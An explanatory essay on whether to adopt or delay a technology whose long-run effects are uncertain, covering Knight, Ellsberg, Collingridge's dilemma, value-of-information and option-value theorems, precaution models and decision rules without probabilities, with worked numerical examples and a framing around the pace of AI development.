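# Acting or waiting when a technology's long-run effects are unknown: irreversibility, the value of information and the pace of AI

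## The decision problem and the evidence that bears on it

A firm, regulator or legislature that controls a new technology has to decide when and how widely to adopt it. It can adopt the technology everywhere at once, adopt it only in one region or for a limited number of users, or hold it back and reconsider later. This choice has come up over nuclear power and large irrigation schemes, and it is now central to a dispute over how fast the developers of artificial intelligence (AI) should go.

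The decision whether to go ahead with a technology or wait has troubled economists, philosophers and planners when nobody can give reliable probabilities for its long-run effects and some of the possible outcomes are permanent. If the probabilities were reliable and mistakes could be reversed, this would be ordinary business planning. Without those conditions, much depends on whether anyone learns anything during the wait and what people go without in the meantime.

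### Known odds, unknown odds and unlisted outcomes

The economist Frank Knight gave the subject its basic vocabulary in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation (as with dice) or from past records (as with fire insurance). He called everything else "uncertainty", which he said arises when a situation is so unlike others that nobody can assemble a group of similar instances to count. The first large release of a new technology fits that description very well.

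Economists now often call the case of unknown odds ambiguity. The standard illustration, which Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, uses one urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. Weisbach (2015), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on law and deep uncertainty, explains that many people prefer to bet on the known urn whether the winning colour is black or red. If these preferences reflected judgments of probability, they would imply that black and red each have a chance below one half in the unknown urn, which is impossible because the two chances must add up to one. Either people who choose this way are making a mistake, or they are responding to something that a single probability leaves out.

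In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) ranks events by how uncertain they are. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is slightly uncertain and the weather is moderately so. The most uncertain are the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention. He wrote of these, "We simply do not know." He added that people must act anyway, so they behave as if they had properly calculated the advantages and probabilities.

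The distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty is famous, but it is less clear whether it should change what anyone does. Knight himself thought it made no practical difference to a person facing one isolated case, who turns his opinion into a probability and treats it like any other gamble. He added that sensible people hardly ever regard a case as wholly isolated, except where a whole fortune or a life is at stake. That exception is awkward for anyone who holds that unknown odds call for special caution with the most dangerous technologies, since choices about those technologies come closest to staking everything once. But Knight was describing how people behave, and decision theorists have proposed several competing rules for how people ought to choose without agreed probabilities.

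With a new technology, the list of possible outcomes may be incomplete, a condition that decision theorists call unawareness. Someone who bets on Ellsberg's unknown urn, by contrast, knows that the ball will be red or black. Knight briefly allowed for unawareness when he mentioned occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that it would be odd to call them errors of judgment. Forecasts for the Channel Tunnel had a milder form of this problem. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) reports that most of the studies left out competition from low-cost airlines and the ferry operators' price cuts, and that twenty years after opening in 1994 the tunnel still had not reached the predicted number of passengers. Better probabilities for the variables in those models would not have helped much, because the trouble came from variables the models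 left out.

Planners use a broader term, deep uncertainty, which Marchau and colleagues take from a 2003 book by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes. It applies when experts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of how the system works, the probabilities to put on its main variables, or how to value the outcomes. Unlike the uncertainty in the urn examples, deep uncertainty can therefore arise from disagreement alone, even if every party feels quite sure. The parties may also disagree about values, which no amount of data on the technology would settle.

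Marchau and colleagues report a long argument over whether experts should give probabilities for climate scenarios. One side says emissions are too uncertain for anyone to derive reliable probabilities for the future climate. The other replies that if experts don't give any, non-experts will supply worse ones. The second side has a point that also applies to technology, because a regulator who refuses to state a probability still has to act, and anyone can work out from the action roughly what odds would have justified it.

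### Irreversibility on both sides

A choice is irreversible when nobody can undo it, or can do so only with great difficulty or expense. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has complained that people use the idea loosely. Time runs one way, so every loss is irreversible in some sense. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) distinguishes two more useful meanings. A step may be irreversible because it leaves fewer courses open later; economists call the value of keeping them open "option value". Or it may destroy something that has no substitute, as the extinction of a species does. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) also counts losses that people can only partly repair.

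Irreversibility comes in degrees. A manufacturer can recall a faulty appliance, and a city can close a motorway after years of rebuilding what has grown up around it, but nobody can take back a published method from the people who have read it.

Waiting can cause permanent losses too. If a regulator holds back a drug that works for two years, later approval cannot undo the deaths of patients who needed it in the meantime. The background hazard is the risk of death or catastrophe that continues from year to year while a technology is held back, and anyone arguing for delay has to weigh it against the danger of going ahead. In an earlier article, *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein made a more general point about the precautionary principle, the family of rules under which lack of proof of harm is no reason to put off protective measures. He argued that because there are risks on every side,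 a rule of precaution against all of them would forbid every option, including doing nothing.

A society that waits can usually still adopt the technology next year, but one that adopts it may be unable to go back to waiting. This asymmetry favours delay, but it concerns only flexibility. It does not extend to irreplaceable losses, because a death that the technology causes and a death that it would have prevented are equally final.

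### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology early in its life, but know too little about its harms at that stage to justify a change. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could have altered its design and use with little trouble, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Later generations could see the damage, but by then they had built their towns around cars.

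Thinking harder would not fully remove this early ignorance. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that young technologies are still changing shape, and that their effects become evident only as people deploy them, scale them up and build social and economic life around them. People can sometimes learn about a technology through time and research without using it more widely (learning by waiting), but sometimes they can learn only by building or using more of it (learning by doing). If Collingridge's account held without exception, delaying a technology would preserve people's ability to change it while teaching them very little about what to change. But *Social Control of Technological Risks* also finds that the tension between knowledge and control is much more severe for some issues than for others, so how much people would learn by waiting has to be judged separately for each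 technology.

Collingridge gave up on prediction but not on control, and looked for ways to make mistakes less harmful and easier to correct. He called a decision highly "corrigible" if people can discover quickly and at little expense that it was wrong, if it does little damage in the meantime, and if they can soon put it right. In practice, Genus and Stirling explain, this means keeping several technical options open and preferring those that would cost little to remedy. Where nobody knows the cost of a remedy, decision-makers should prefer options with low fixed costs, so that they lose less money if the choice proves mistaken. Many small units are better than a few large ones, and short lead times are better than long ones. Collingridge's cautionary cases were nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle, all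 big, slow to build, expensive and dependent on special infrastructure. He also saw that technologies become hard to change for reasons other than size. Other technologies come to depend on them, competitors race to improve the same design instead of trying another, and experts with a stake in the design shield it from criticism.

Keeping a technology correctable costs money, as Collingridge admitted, and the philosopher Marvin Croy based his main objection on this. In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) asks how much corrigibility a developer should pay for. The answer depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which by Collingridge's own account nobody can know early on. If no one in 1908 could foresee exhaust pollution, no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring it. Croy adds that some problems, such as finding a cure for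 AIDS, are too urgent for the slow and flexible approach.

Collingridge's partial answer, which Croy quotes, is that one can judge how flexible a system is from the system itself, without knowing what will happen to it. That seems right. Without forecasting energy demand, an engineer can see that a reactor with a ten-year lead time is harder to correct than a rooftop panel. But the engineer cannot tell from the design whether the extra flexibility is worth what must be given up for it, so Croy's objection stands on that point. Croy's own proposal is more modest than Collingridge's. He thinks most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, and that developers should make sure at least some of the alternatives they pursue are easy to correct.

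### A numerical example

The arguments for acting and for waiting are easier to compare in a small example. Suppose a technology is worth +100 if it turns out safe and −200 if harmful, in whatever units the chooser cares about, and never adopting it is worth 0. The chance of harm is 0.3, and adoption cannot be reversed. Anything postponed by one period is worth 0.8 as much, so a benefit of 100 that arrives one period late counts as 80 today. The lost fifth represents everything people lose by the delay, including deaths that the technology would have prevented.

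The expected value of adopting now is each outcome multiplied by its probability, added together:

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−200) = 70 − 60 = 10.

Adopting has an expected value of ten and not adopting has a value of zero, so a chooser who cared only about expected value and had to make a final decision today would adopt. We can't yet tell whether waiting a period would be better, because we haven't specified what the chooser would know by then.

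The example leaves out most of what makes the real problem hard. It has a single agreed probability, which makes it a case of risk in Knight's sense, and only two possible outcomes, both known from the start. There is one chooser with no rivals, and adoption is all or nothing and wholly irreversible. Dropping these simplifications one at a time would show whether the answer changes.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

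Theorems about waiting are certain, given their assumptions. In the first chapter of his book, Knight argued that theory is valuable for working out what would happen under simplified conditions, so long as people remember those conditions. The usual error, he wrote, is to forget them and draw sweeping conclusions for policy. A theorem that assumes information will arrive during the wait does not apply to a technology that people can learn about only by using it. The same caution applies to economic models of AI adoption and of catastrophe, and modelers must also often choose the key numbers themselves. Such models are more reliable for identifying which number the answer depends on than for the answer itself.

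Philosophical arguments can expose an inconsistency in a principle or show that it has consequences its defenders would not accept, but they cannot establish how often new technologies go wrong. Computer simulations can test a plan against thousands of possible futures and identify those in which it fails, but only if somebody thought to include them. For example, the plan for the Channel Tunnel would have passed a simulation that left out competition from budget airlines.

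Laboratory experiments record what people do, usually for small sums, and their results can be fragile. Weisbach reports a review by the economist Stefan Trautmann, who found that measured ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown odds, varies widely with the method used. When the same subjects faced two versions of the urn problem, only about 12 per cent were consistently averse to ambiguity, and more than 60 per cent chose almost at random. People may even seek ambiguity when events are unlikely or involve losses, which matters for decisions about a small chance of a very large loss. Even if the aversion were robust, Weisbach doubts that citizens would want their officials to share it.

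The history of earlier technologies includes decisions with real stakes and unplanned consequences, which laboratory experiments lack. Collingridge thought that people could learn from a class of similar past decisions how to avoid the biggest mistakes, even when they knew little about the new technology. Knight's difficulty also applies here, because someone has to decide which past cases count as similar. The historical record is also biased, because historians can trace the harm from a technology that people adopted far more easily than the good that would have come from one they abandoned, and because the record cannot include a catastrophe that left no survivors.

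Surveys of experts and the public measure opinion, which affects what governments can do but is weaker evidence about the future. Keynes wrote that people who do not know what will happen often defer to the majority, and he warned that a view formed by people copying one another can change suddenly and violently. A thousand respondents who agree may therefore have made far fewer than a thousand independent judgments. The AI pauses of 2026 bear more directly on the question than any survey, because they can show whether developers are able to stop and what they learn while they do. But the pauses are few and recent, and nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

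## Theorems on the value of information and of keeping options open

Whether the chooser in the numerical example should wait depends on what the chooser would learn by waiting. In the simplest case, a free and perfectly reliable verdict on the technology is available today. With probability 0.7 the verdict is "safe", and the chooser adopts and gains 100. With probability 0.3 it is "harmful", and the chooser declines and gets 0. The expected value is 70, compared with 10 for adopting without the verdict, so the verdict is worth 60.

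That difference is the value of information, or how much better someone can expect a decision to turn out if they learn something before making it. Economists and statisticians have proved many theorems about it and about the related value of keeping a choice open until the information comes. Much of this work supports the intuition that people who expect to know more later should avoid permanent steps now, but the intuition applies less generally than it seems to.

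### Why free information cannot hurt a lone chooser

A chooser who receives news can always ignore it and do what seemed best beforehand. News therefore cannot lower the expected value of the decision, and it raises that value if some possible finding would make a different option better. In symbols, if U(a) is the value of option a and Y is the news,

E[ max over a of E(U(a) | Y) ] ≥ max over a of E[U(a)].

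On the left, the chooser picks the best option after each possible piece of news, and we average over the news. On the right, the chooser has to pick the same option whatever the news. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967 to explain why a rational person should bother to collect more evidence.

In the early 1950s another statistician, David Blackwell, had worked out what makes one source of information better than another. As Epstein (1980) explains in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, one source is more informative than another if every user would do at least as well by consulting it, whatever their aims and options. Merging two messages into one, which statisticians call garbling, makes a source less informative. For example, a laboratory garbles its findings if it can tell a mild fault from a severe one but reports both as "cause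 for concern".

Information has no value for a decision if no possible finding would change it. In the example, adoption breaks even when the chance of harm is one third, because two thirds of 100 equals one third of 200. The chance starts at 0.3. If a study could raise it to 0.32 at most, the chooser would adopt the technology whatever the study found, so the study would have no value here. A study that might raise the chance to 0.4 would have some value, because the chooser would then decide against adoption. Likewise, a regulator who will approve a technology whatever the trials find gains nothing by waiting for them.

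Good's result applies to one person who has a single set of probabilities, maximises expected utility and gives up nothing to get the information. A person without a single set of probabilities may prefer not to know. A developer whose rivals will not wait may lose more by pausing than it gains from what it learns.

### What one period of waiting is worth

In the example, the chooser must wait one period for the verdict, and any postponed payoff is worth only 0.8 times as much. Adopting at once yields 10. Waiting yields 0.8 × 70 = 56 if the chooser learns perfectly, which is 46 more than adopting at once. If the chooser learns nothing, they adopt anyway, one period late, and get 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is 2 less than adopting at once.

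Most real waits would fall between these extremes. Suppose that researchers use the period to run a test that catches a harmful technology with probability s and never raises a false alarm. After an alarm, the chooser declines. Without one the chooser adopts, and gets 100 if the technology is safe and −200 if the test missed the harm. The value of waiting is then

0.8 × [0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × (1 − s) × 200] = 8 + 48s.

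This exceeds 10 when s is above 2/48, or about 4 per cent. Waiting is therefore worthwhile even if the test detects only 5 of every 100 harmful technologies.

That is a very low threshold, largely because of the numbers in the example. Adoption was barely worthwhile, so postponing it loses only 2. The factor of 0.8 also shrinks the harm, which seems wrong for a permanent catastrophe, since that would be nearly as bad a year later. If only the benefit shrinks, waiting with the same test is worth 56 − 60 × (1 − s), or 60s − 4, and the test has to catch harm about 23 per cent of the time for waiting to be better than adopting immediately.

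The starting estimate of the probability of harm, p, matters even more. Under the original discounting, adopting now is worth 100 − 300p, and waiting for a perfect verdict is worth 80 × (1 − p). The two are equal at p = 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Below that, the chooser should adopt immediately, even though waiting a single period would reveal for certain whether the technology is harmful. Two people can therefore agree about how much research would reveal and how much value delay would lose, and still disagree about waiting because one puts the chance of harm at 5 per cent and the other at 30.

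### Quasi-option value

Environmental economists developed the theory of such waits while thinking about wild land. Its founding papers were Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). Henry considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their expected values will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they do not mind risk.

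Fisher (1997) set out the model compactly in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. A planner decides in each of two periods whether a tract of land should be developed, and development is permanent. Let B₁(0) and B₁(1) be the first-period benefits of wild and developed land. The second-period benefits, B₂(0, θ) and B₂(1, θ), depend on an unknown θ, which the planner will learn at the start of the second period. Developing now has the value

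B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)],

because the land stays developed whatever θ turns out to be. Preserving now and choosing again after learning θ has the value

B₁(0) + E[ max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)} ].

A planner who preserves the land but overlooks the coming information in effect makes the second decision today, on the basis of averages:

B₁(0) + max{ E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)] }.

The second expression minus the third is the quasi-option value. It can't be negative, for the same reason that free information can't hurt. Fisher says that replacing uncertain benefits with their averages may seem irrational, but that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including him, have done it. He distinguishes quasi-option value from an older "option value" in environmental economics, which arises from risk aversion and can be positive or negative.

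Michael Hanemann gave the clearest interpretation of quasi-option value in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989). As Fisher explains, it is a conditional value of information. It is what the news would be worth to a planner who has not yet developed the land, since a planner who has developed it can no longer act on the news.

In the running example, adopting the technology corresponds to developing the land. The gain of 46 from waiting and learning perfectly has two parts. Waiting without learning anything lowers the value from 10 to 8, a loss of 2. Learning during the wait raises it from 8 to 56, a quasi-option value of 48. Hanemann found that quasi-option value differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole but is bounded by it. Here the value of information is a lower bound of 46, the difference between adopting now for 10 and waiting for 56. The quasi-option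 value is 2 higher because it is measured from waiting without learning, which the chooser would never pick.

A positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify waiting, because the loss from delay can be larger. If the chance of harm is 5 per cent, adopting now is worth 85, waiting in ignorance 68 and waiting for a perfect verdict 76. The verdict adds 8 to the value of waiting, which is the quasi-option value, but postponement alone loses 17, so the chooser should go ahead.

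The land model also assumes that people can learn by waiting, which Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call "independent learning". This is reasonable for some technologies. For example, toxicologists can study a chemical in animals before a factory is built. But where people can learn only by using a technology, a complete ban would also prevent learning. The value of information then counts in favour of at least some use, so economic models of AI adoption have to specify how people learn.

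### The investor's version

Firms face a similar choice when deciding whether to build a factory. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) points out that most investment spending is largely irreversible and that firms can usually delay it while they learn about prices and costs. He later wrote the standard textbook, *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), with Avinash Dixit. It introduces the problem with the example of a widget factory.

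The factory costs 1,600 dollars and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for 200 dollars this year. Next year the price will move to 300 or 100, with equal chances, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 per cent. Since the average future price is 200, building now has an expected value of

−1,600 + 200 + 200/0.1 = 600 dollars.

By the usual rule of investing whenever the expected value is positive, the firm should build now. But if it waits a year, it can see whether the price has gone up and build only if it has. In today's money, that plan is worth 0.5 × (−1,600/1.1 + 300/0.1), or about 773 dollars. That is 173 dollars more than building now, even though the firm gives up this year's sale.

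The gain from waiting comes entirely from avoiding a mistake. If the price next year is 100 dollars, a factory that costs 1,600 dollars would bring in only 1,100, so a firm that had already built would be 500 dollars worse off than one that had not. The probability of this loss is one half, so avoiding it is worth about 227 dollars today, after discounting by a year. Waiting also means losing this year's 200-dollar sale, but paying for the factory a year later saves about 145 dollars, so the net cost of delay is about 55 dollars.

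Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, proved that this comparison gives the general rule. An investor should commit to an irreversible project only when the cost of waiting another period exceeds the probability that the next period will reveal the commitment as a mistake, multiplied by the mistake's expected size. In the running example, the probability is 0.3 and the size in today's terms is 160, so the product is 48, as before. Waiting costs only 2, so it is better to wait.

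Only bad news affects the second side of the rule, and economists call this the bad news principle. If the good price in the factory example were 400 instead of 300, building now would be worth 1,100 dollars and waiting about 1,273, so the advantage of waiting would still be 173. If the bad price were 50 instead of 100, the advantage would rise to about 423 dollars. Bernanke showed that the principle holds for people who like risk as well as for those who avoid it. The principle also makes expected value an unreliable guide to timing, because a firm may be right to start a project with a small positive value today and put off one with a very large value.

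This result gives weaker support for caution with new technologies when waiting uses up part of the benefit, because the size of the good outcome then affects the decision. In the factory example, a better outcome next year does not raise the cost of waiting, because the firm loses only this year's sale at this year's price. But with a technology that saves lives, a larger benefit usually means a larger loss for every year of delay. If the benefit in the running example were 500 instead of 100, with everything else unchanged, adopting now would be worth 290 and waiting for a perfect verdict only 280.

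Bernanke's second limit is that uncertainty gives a reason to wait only if time will reduce it. Uncertainty "not likely to be shortly reduced does not affect the investment decision". Someone who argues for delaying a technology because nobody understands its long-run effects must therefore also argue that people will understand them better when the delay ends.

Bernanke illustrates the role of early ignorance with an urn. The share of white marbles in it is an investor's estimate of the chance of a favourable outcome, and after each observation the investor adds one marble, white for good news and black for bad. One more marble can change the share a great deal when the urn holds four, but hardly changes it when the urn holds four hundred. Bernanke proved that, for the same share of white marbles, an investor with fewer marbles in the urn should commit less. So the case for holding back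 is strongest when evidence is scarce and more is on its way, and it weakens as evidence accumulates, even if the estimate stays the same.

A firm usually has more than two dates to choose from. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel, in "The Value of Waiting to Invest" (1986), worked out how good a project must be before a firm should stop waiting, if it can invest at any moment and the project's value keeps drifting at random. In the simplest version, the cost I is fixed and the firm should invest when the project's value V reaches

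V* = β / (β − 1) × I.

β is the root greater than 1 of the equation ½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0. Here σ measures how much the project's value V fluctuates from year to year, r is the interest rate, and δ is the income the firm forgoes each year by not having the project, as a share of V. With σ at 20 per cent and both r and δ at 4 per cent, β equals 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. Doubling σ alone raises this threshold to about 3.7 times the cost, while doubling δ alone lowers it to about 1.4 times.

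The thresholds are striking because the ordinary rule is to invest as soon as V exceeds I. They also express the dispute between speed and delay in terms of two quantities, the expected flow of news and the yearly loss from waiting. Investors estimate σ from the past prices of similar assets, so anyone applying the formula to a new technology without such a history would have to make up the figure.

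Fisher argued that the investors' option value and the environmental economists' quasi-option value are the same thing. He is right that both depend on flexibility and learning together, since an option to postpone is worthless to someone who will learn nothing. But his subtraction cancels terms that are equal only if waiting would be the better choice even without any news. That condition fails in the running example, where the investors' measure is 46 and the environmental economists' is 48. The difference is the loss from waiting without learning anything. In the factory example the two measures are about 173 and 227 dollars.

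### When more learning calls for less caution

So far, the prospect of learning has never made an irreversible step more attractive. Epstein proved that it never does when the choice is all or nothing. Someone who would hold back when expecting a little information would also hold back when expecting more, because the information can help only someone who has not committed. The result, which he called trivial to derive, covers the running example.

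He found that the same intuition holds in some richer settings. Suppose a planner can pave any share of a stretch of farmland for a highway, and can pave more later but cannot undo the paving. The more he expects to learn, the less he should pave at first. Similarly, a producer who can order machines cheaply now or at a higher price later should order fewer at first if better information is coming. But extra detail does not affect the planner's first decision if it only separates two messages that would both lead him to keep all the remaining farmland.

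The intuition fails for savings. Suppose a person spends a fortune over three periods and will learn something, before the second, about the return on savings carried into the third. Spending is irreversible, since money spent now is not available later. The prospect of better information gives the person a reason to save more, so as to have more to invest once it arrives, but also a reason to spend more today, because they can expect to manage the remaining money better and so be better off later.

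Which effect is larger depends on the person's relative risk aversion, a number that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as someone gets richer. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of a further unit if this number is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if the number is 2. Epstein found that the prospect of more information raises saving when relative risk aversion is below 1, lowers it when it is above 1, and makes no difference when it is exactly 1.

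He found a similar ambiguity for a firm that buys machines now and hires workers later, once it knows more about the price of its product. If workers can easily replace machines, a firm that expects to learn more should buy fewer machines and adjust by hiring. If machines and workers are useful mainly in combination, the firm may need to commit to more machines now to keep open the option of using extra workers productively if the price turns out to be high.

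The general test in these cases is how the amount by which a little more of the first-period choice would raise expected value varies with what the chooser will later believe. Better information leads to more of the choice if this amount is a convex function of those beliefs, and to less if it is concave. Convex means that averaging the amount over two beliefs never gives less than its value at the belief midway between them. If the function is neither convex nor concave, Epstein showed that better information can lead to more of the choice in some cases and less in others. There is therefore no general rule that people who expect to learn more should act more cautiously.

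Later economists have disagreed about how much this matters. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the cautious intuition holds more widely than most people recognise, and does so whenever information is worth more to a more flexible chooser. It accepts that the intuition fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. The same exception arises in Epstein's savings problem, where a coefficient above 1 implies this unwillingness.

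### Prudence and early prevention

The land model also leaves out direct harm to later generations, which matters for pollution and other technologies whose damage builds up with use. Paving a field limits what the planner can do later, while emitting carbon dioxide also adds to the damage later generations face, because the gas stays in the air. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied when the prospect of better science justifies stronger prevention today in such a case, which they took as an economic reading of the precautionary principle.

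In their model, society consumes a product in two periods, in amounts c₁ and c₂. A fraction δ of the first amount is still present in the second period (this δ is unrelated to the forgone income above). Each unit present then does an unknown amount of damage x. Second-period welfare is therefore

v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂)),

where v is a utility function. Before choosing c₂, society learns something about x. The economists compared two societies that face the same risk and differ only in how much their scientists will find out. Will the society with better scientists use less of the product at first?

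As in the savings problem, better science has two opposing effects on the case for sacrifice now. It lets society match its later consumption to the danger, which makes the future richer on average and weakens the reason for sacrifice now. Gollier and colleagues call this the wealth effect. But a society that expects to respond to news will consume a lot after good news and little after bad, so its future consumption is more variable from today's standpoint. This precautionary effect strengthens the reason for sacrifice now if people are prudent in the technical sense, meaning that they save more when their future income becomes riskier.

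The precautionary effect dominates only if absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, is more than twice absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′. If P = 2A, there is no net effect. For a person with constant relative risk aversion γ who consumes an amount w, A is γ/w and P is (γ + 1)/w, so the condition becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, which means γ must be below 1.

It is unclear whether γ is below 1, since Gollier and colleagues report estimates from 0.1 to 100. They note that explaining the high returns on shares would take a value of around 30. If the true value is well above 1, the prospect of better science is a reason to use more of the suspect product today. They also found that the condition gives a complete answer only for one family of utility functions, which includes the most common ones, or for risks that are small or have just two possible outcomes. For any utility function outside that family, some combination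 of risk and improvement in knowledge reverses the expected effect.

They then added an irreversibility by assuming that society cannot remove the product from the environment faster than it decays. This favours caution when P ≥ 2A. When the condition fails, the irreversibility and the attitude to risk have opposite effects. In a numerical example, the damage from each unit consumed was either 1.15 or 0.8, with equal chances, and research could shift those chances to as much as 70 to 30. With a γ of 0.5, going from no research to the best research cut early consumption from 10 to 4 if society could remove the product freely, and to less than 2 if it could not. With a γ of 2, better research raised early consumption in the reversible version, but in the irreversible version the effect changed direction as the research improved.

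Economic models of climate change often use a value of exactly 1 because it makes the mathematics easy. Gollier and colleagues suggest that this choice may help explain why, in well-known models, future learning hardly affects how much to cut emissions now. People have used that result to defend modest cuts.

The precautionary principle does not depend entirely on γ, because the theorem concerns only the extra caution that the prospect of better science would justify. A society may have good reason to limit a dangerous product strictly even if the promise of research leads it to relax those limits a little. The model also assumes that damage is proportional to use, so it fits a chemical that accumulates in soil better than an all-or-nothing step. For such a step, Epstein's simpler theorem still favours holding back when more learning is expected. In *Option Value and Precaution*, Gollier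 and Treich nevertheless judge that, once these other effects are counted, there is only a weak economic basis for the general prescription to take more precautions now because knowledge will improve.

### When the precaution is irreversible too

Prevention can also be hard to undo. According to Gollier and colleagues, Charles Kolstad made this point in 1996 about equipment for controlling pollution. If a country builds the equipment and then learns that the damage is low, it cannot immediately recover the money. When Kolstad required that later controls be at least as strict as earlier ones, the prospect of learning no longer favoured early action. In 1997, Alistair Ulph and David Ulph showed that even in a textbook model of global warming, where the damage is what lasts, the irreversibility effect can favour higher emissions today.

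The OECD's discussion of cost-benefit analysis also notes that policy and investment costs may be as irreversible as the damage they are meant to prevent. It gives the example of fishing boats, which have only one use. In a later paper on the timing of environmental policy, Pindyck showed that the sunk cost of a policy is a reason to delay it, because waiting keeps open the option of not paying, while lasting damage is a reason to adopt it early, because acting early keeps open the option of an undamaged environment. An analyst who counts only one of these effects will find an option value only on the side he started from.

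The first question about a new technology is how far people can reverse its adoption. Suppose that in the running example they could withdraw a harmful technology quickly enough to limit the loss to 50 instead of 200. Adopting now would then be worth 70 − 15 = 55, and waiting for a perfect verdict would still be worth 56. Making adoption easier to undo would remove nearly all the advantage of waiting, even if no one learned anything new about the technology.

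Waiting can be just as hard to undo. Specialist teams may disperse during a ban, or a temporary restriction may gain defenders who keep it in place. Suppose a one-period wait has a chance q of becoming permanent, which would leave the chooser with 0. If the wait would show for certain whether the technology is harmful, waiting is better than adopting now as long as q is below about 82 per cent. If the wait would bring only a test that catches one harmful technology in ten, waiting is worth 12.8 before allowing for q, and adopting now is better once q reaches 22 per cent.

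## Rules for choosing without agreed probabilities

The calculations about waiting all assumed a single probability of harm, usually 0.3. If one expert puts the probability at 5 per cent, another at 50, and a third refuses to name a figure, there is no agreed probability from which to calculate an expected value. Economists and statisticians have proposed rules that need only a range of probabilities, or none at all, and some philosophers treat the precautionary principle as such a rule.

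### Ellsberg's challenge to single probabilities

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the strongest reason to do without such rules. Heal and Millner (2014) explain his argument in *Uncertainty and Decision Making in Climate Change Economics*. Savage considered a person's preferences among acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. He proved in 1954 that if those preferences obey a few plausible axioms, the person chooses as if they assigned a probability to each state and maximised expected utility. Because these probabilities are derived from the person's preferences, they don't require data about how likely each state is.

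One of the axioms, the sure-thing principle, requires people to ignore any state in which the acts they are comparing have the same outcome. Besides the two urns described earlier, Ellsberg devised a single urn to test this principle. It holds 30 yellow balls and 60 that are red or black in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on yellow than on red to win 100 dollars, because they know yellow has a one-third chance. But they would also rather bet on "red or black", which has a known two-thirds chance, than on "yellow or black". The second pair of bets is the first pair with black added to both as a winning colour. In each pair, both bets have the same outcome if black is drawn, so by Savage's principle anyone who prefers yellow to red should also prefer "yellow or black" to "red or black".

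In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg called this behaviour deliberate and orderly. He suggested that people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates. In a passage that Weisbach quotes, he also reported that many sophisticated people, including Savage, stood by their choices after Ellsberg showed them the conflict with the axioms.

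That makes the pattern hard to dismiss as a slip, although people can persist in a mistake. It is unclear how common the pattern is. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for the odds at which people are indifferent between Ellsberg's risky and ambiguous bets, and found that ambiguity aversion was only a secondary phenomenon. Heal and Millner think reasonable people can disagree about whether it is rational, as they do about how to weigh freedom against equality. They add that Savage himself recommended his theory only for "small worlds", in which people can look before they leap. People cannot do this with the long-run effects of a new technology.

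### Three rules that use no probabilities

So far in the running example, holding back the technology has meant only losing its benefits. Suppose there is a third possibility, in which the technology is safe and people need it against a growing danger, such as an epidemic. In that case, adopting now is still worth 100, but waiting one period leads to a loss of 150 and never adopting leads to a loss of 300. As in the earlier best case, a chooser who waits learns for certain whether the technology is harmful.

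| Option | Safe | Harmful | Delay is disastrous | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 100 | −200 | 100 | −200 | 200 |
| Wait | 80 | 0 | −150 | −150 | 250 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | −300 | −300 | 400 |

Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in the 1940s, is the rule of choosing the option whose worst payoff is least bad. Here that option is waiting, because its worst loss is 150, compared with 200 or 300 for the other options.

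The economist Leonid Hurwicz thought a chooser might also care about the best payoff. His rule gives a weight α, which measures the chooser's pessimism, to an option's worst payoff and 1 − α to its best. Adopting then scores 100 − 300α and waiting 80 − 230α, so the chooser should adopt if α is below 2/7, or about 0.29, and wait if it is higher. Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz later derived the rule from axioms for a chooser with no information about likelihoods, but the axioms do not determine α.

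Minimax regret, which Savage advocated, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The regret of an option in a given state is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state. If the technology is harmful, adopting it loses 200 when the best available payoff is 0, a regret of 200. If delay is disastrous, waiting loses 150 when the best available payoff is 100, a regret of 250. The rule therefore picks adopting now.

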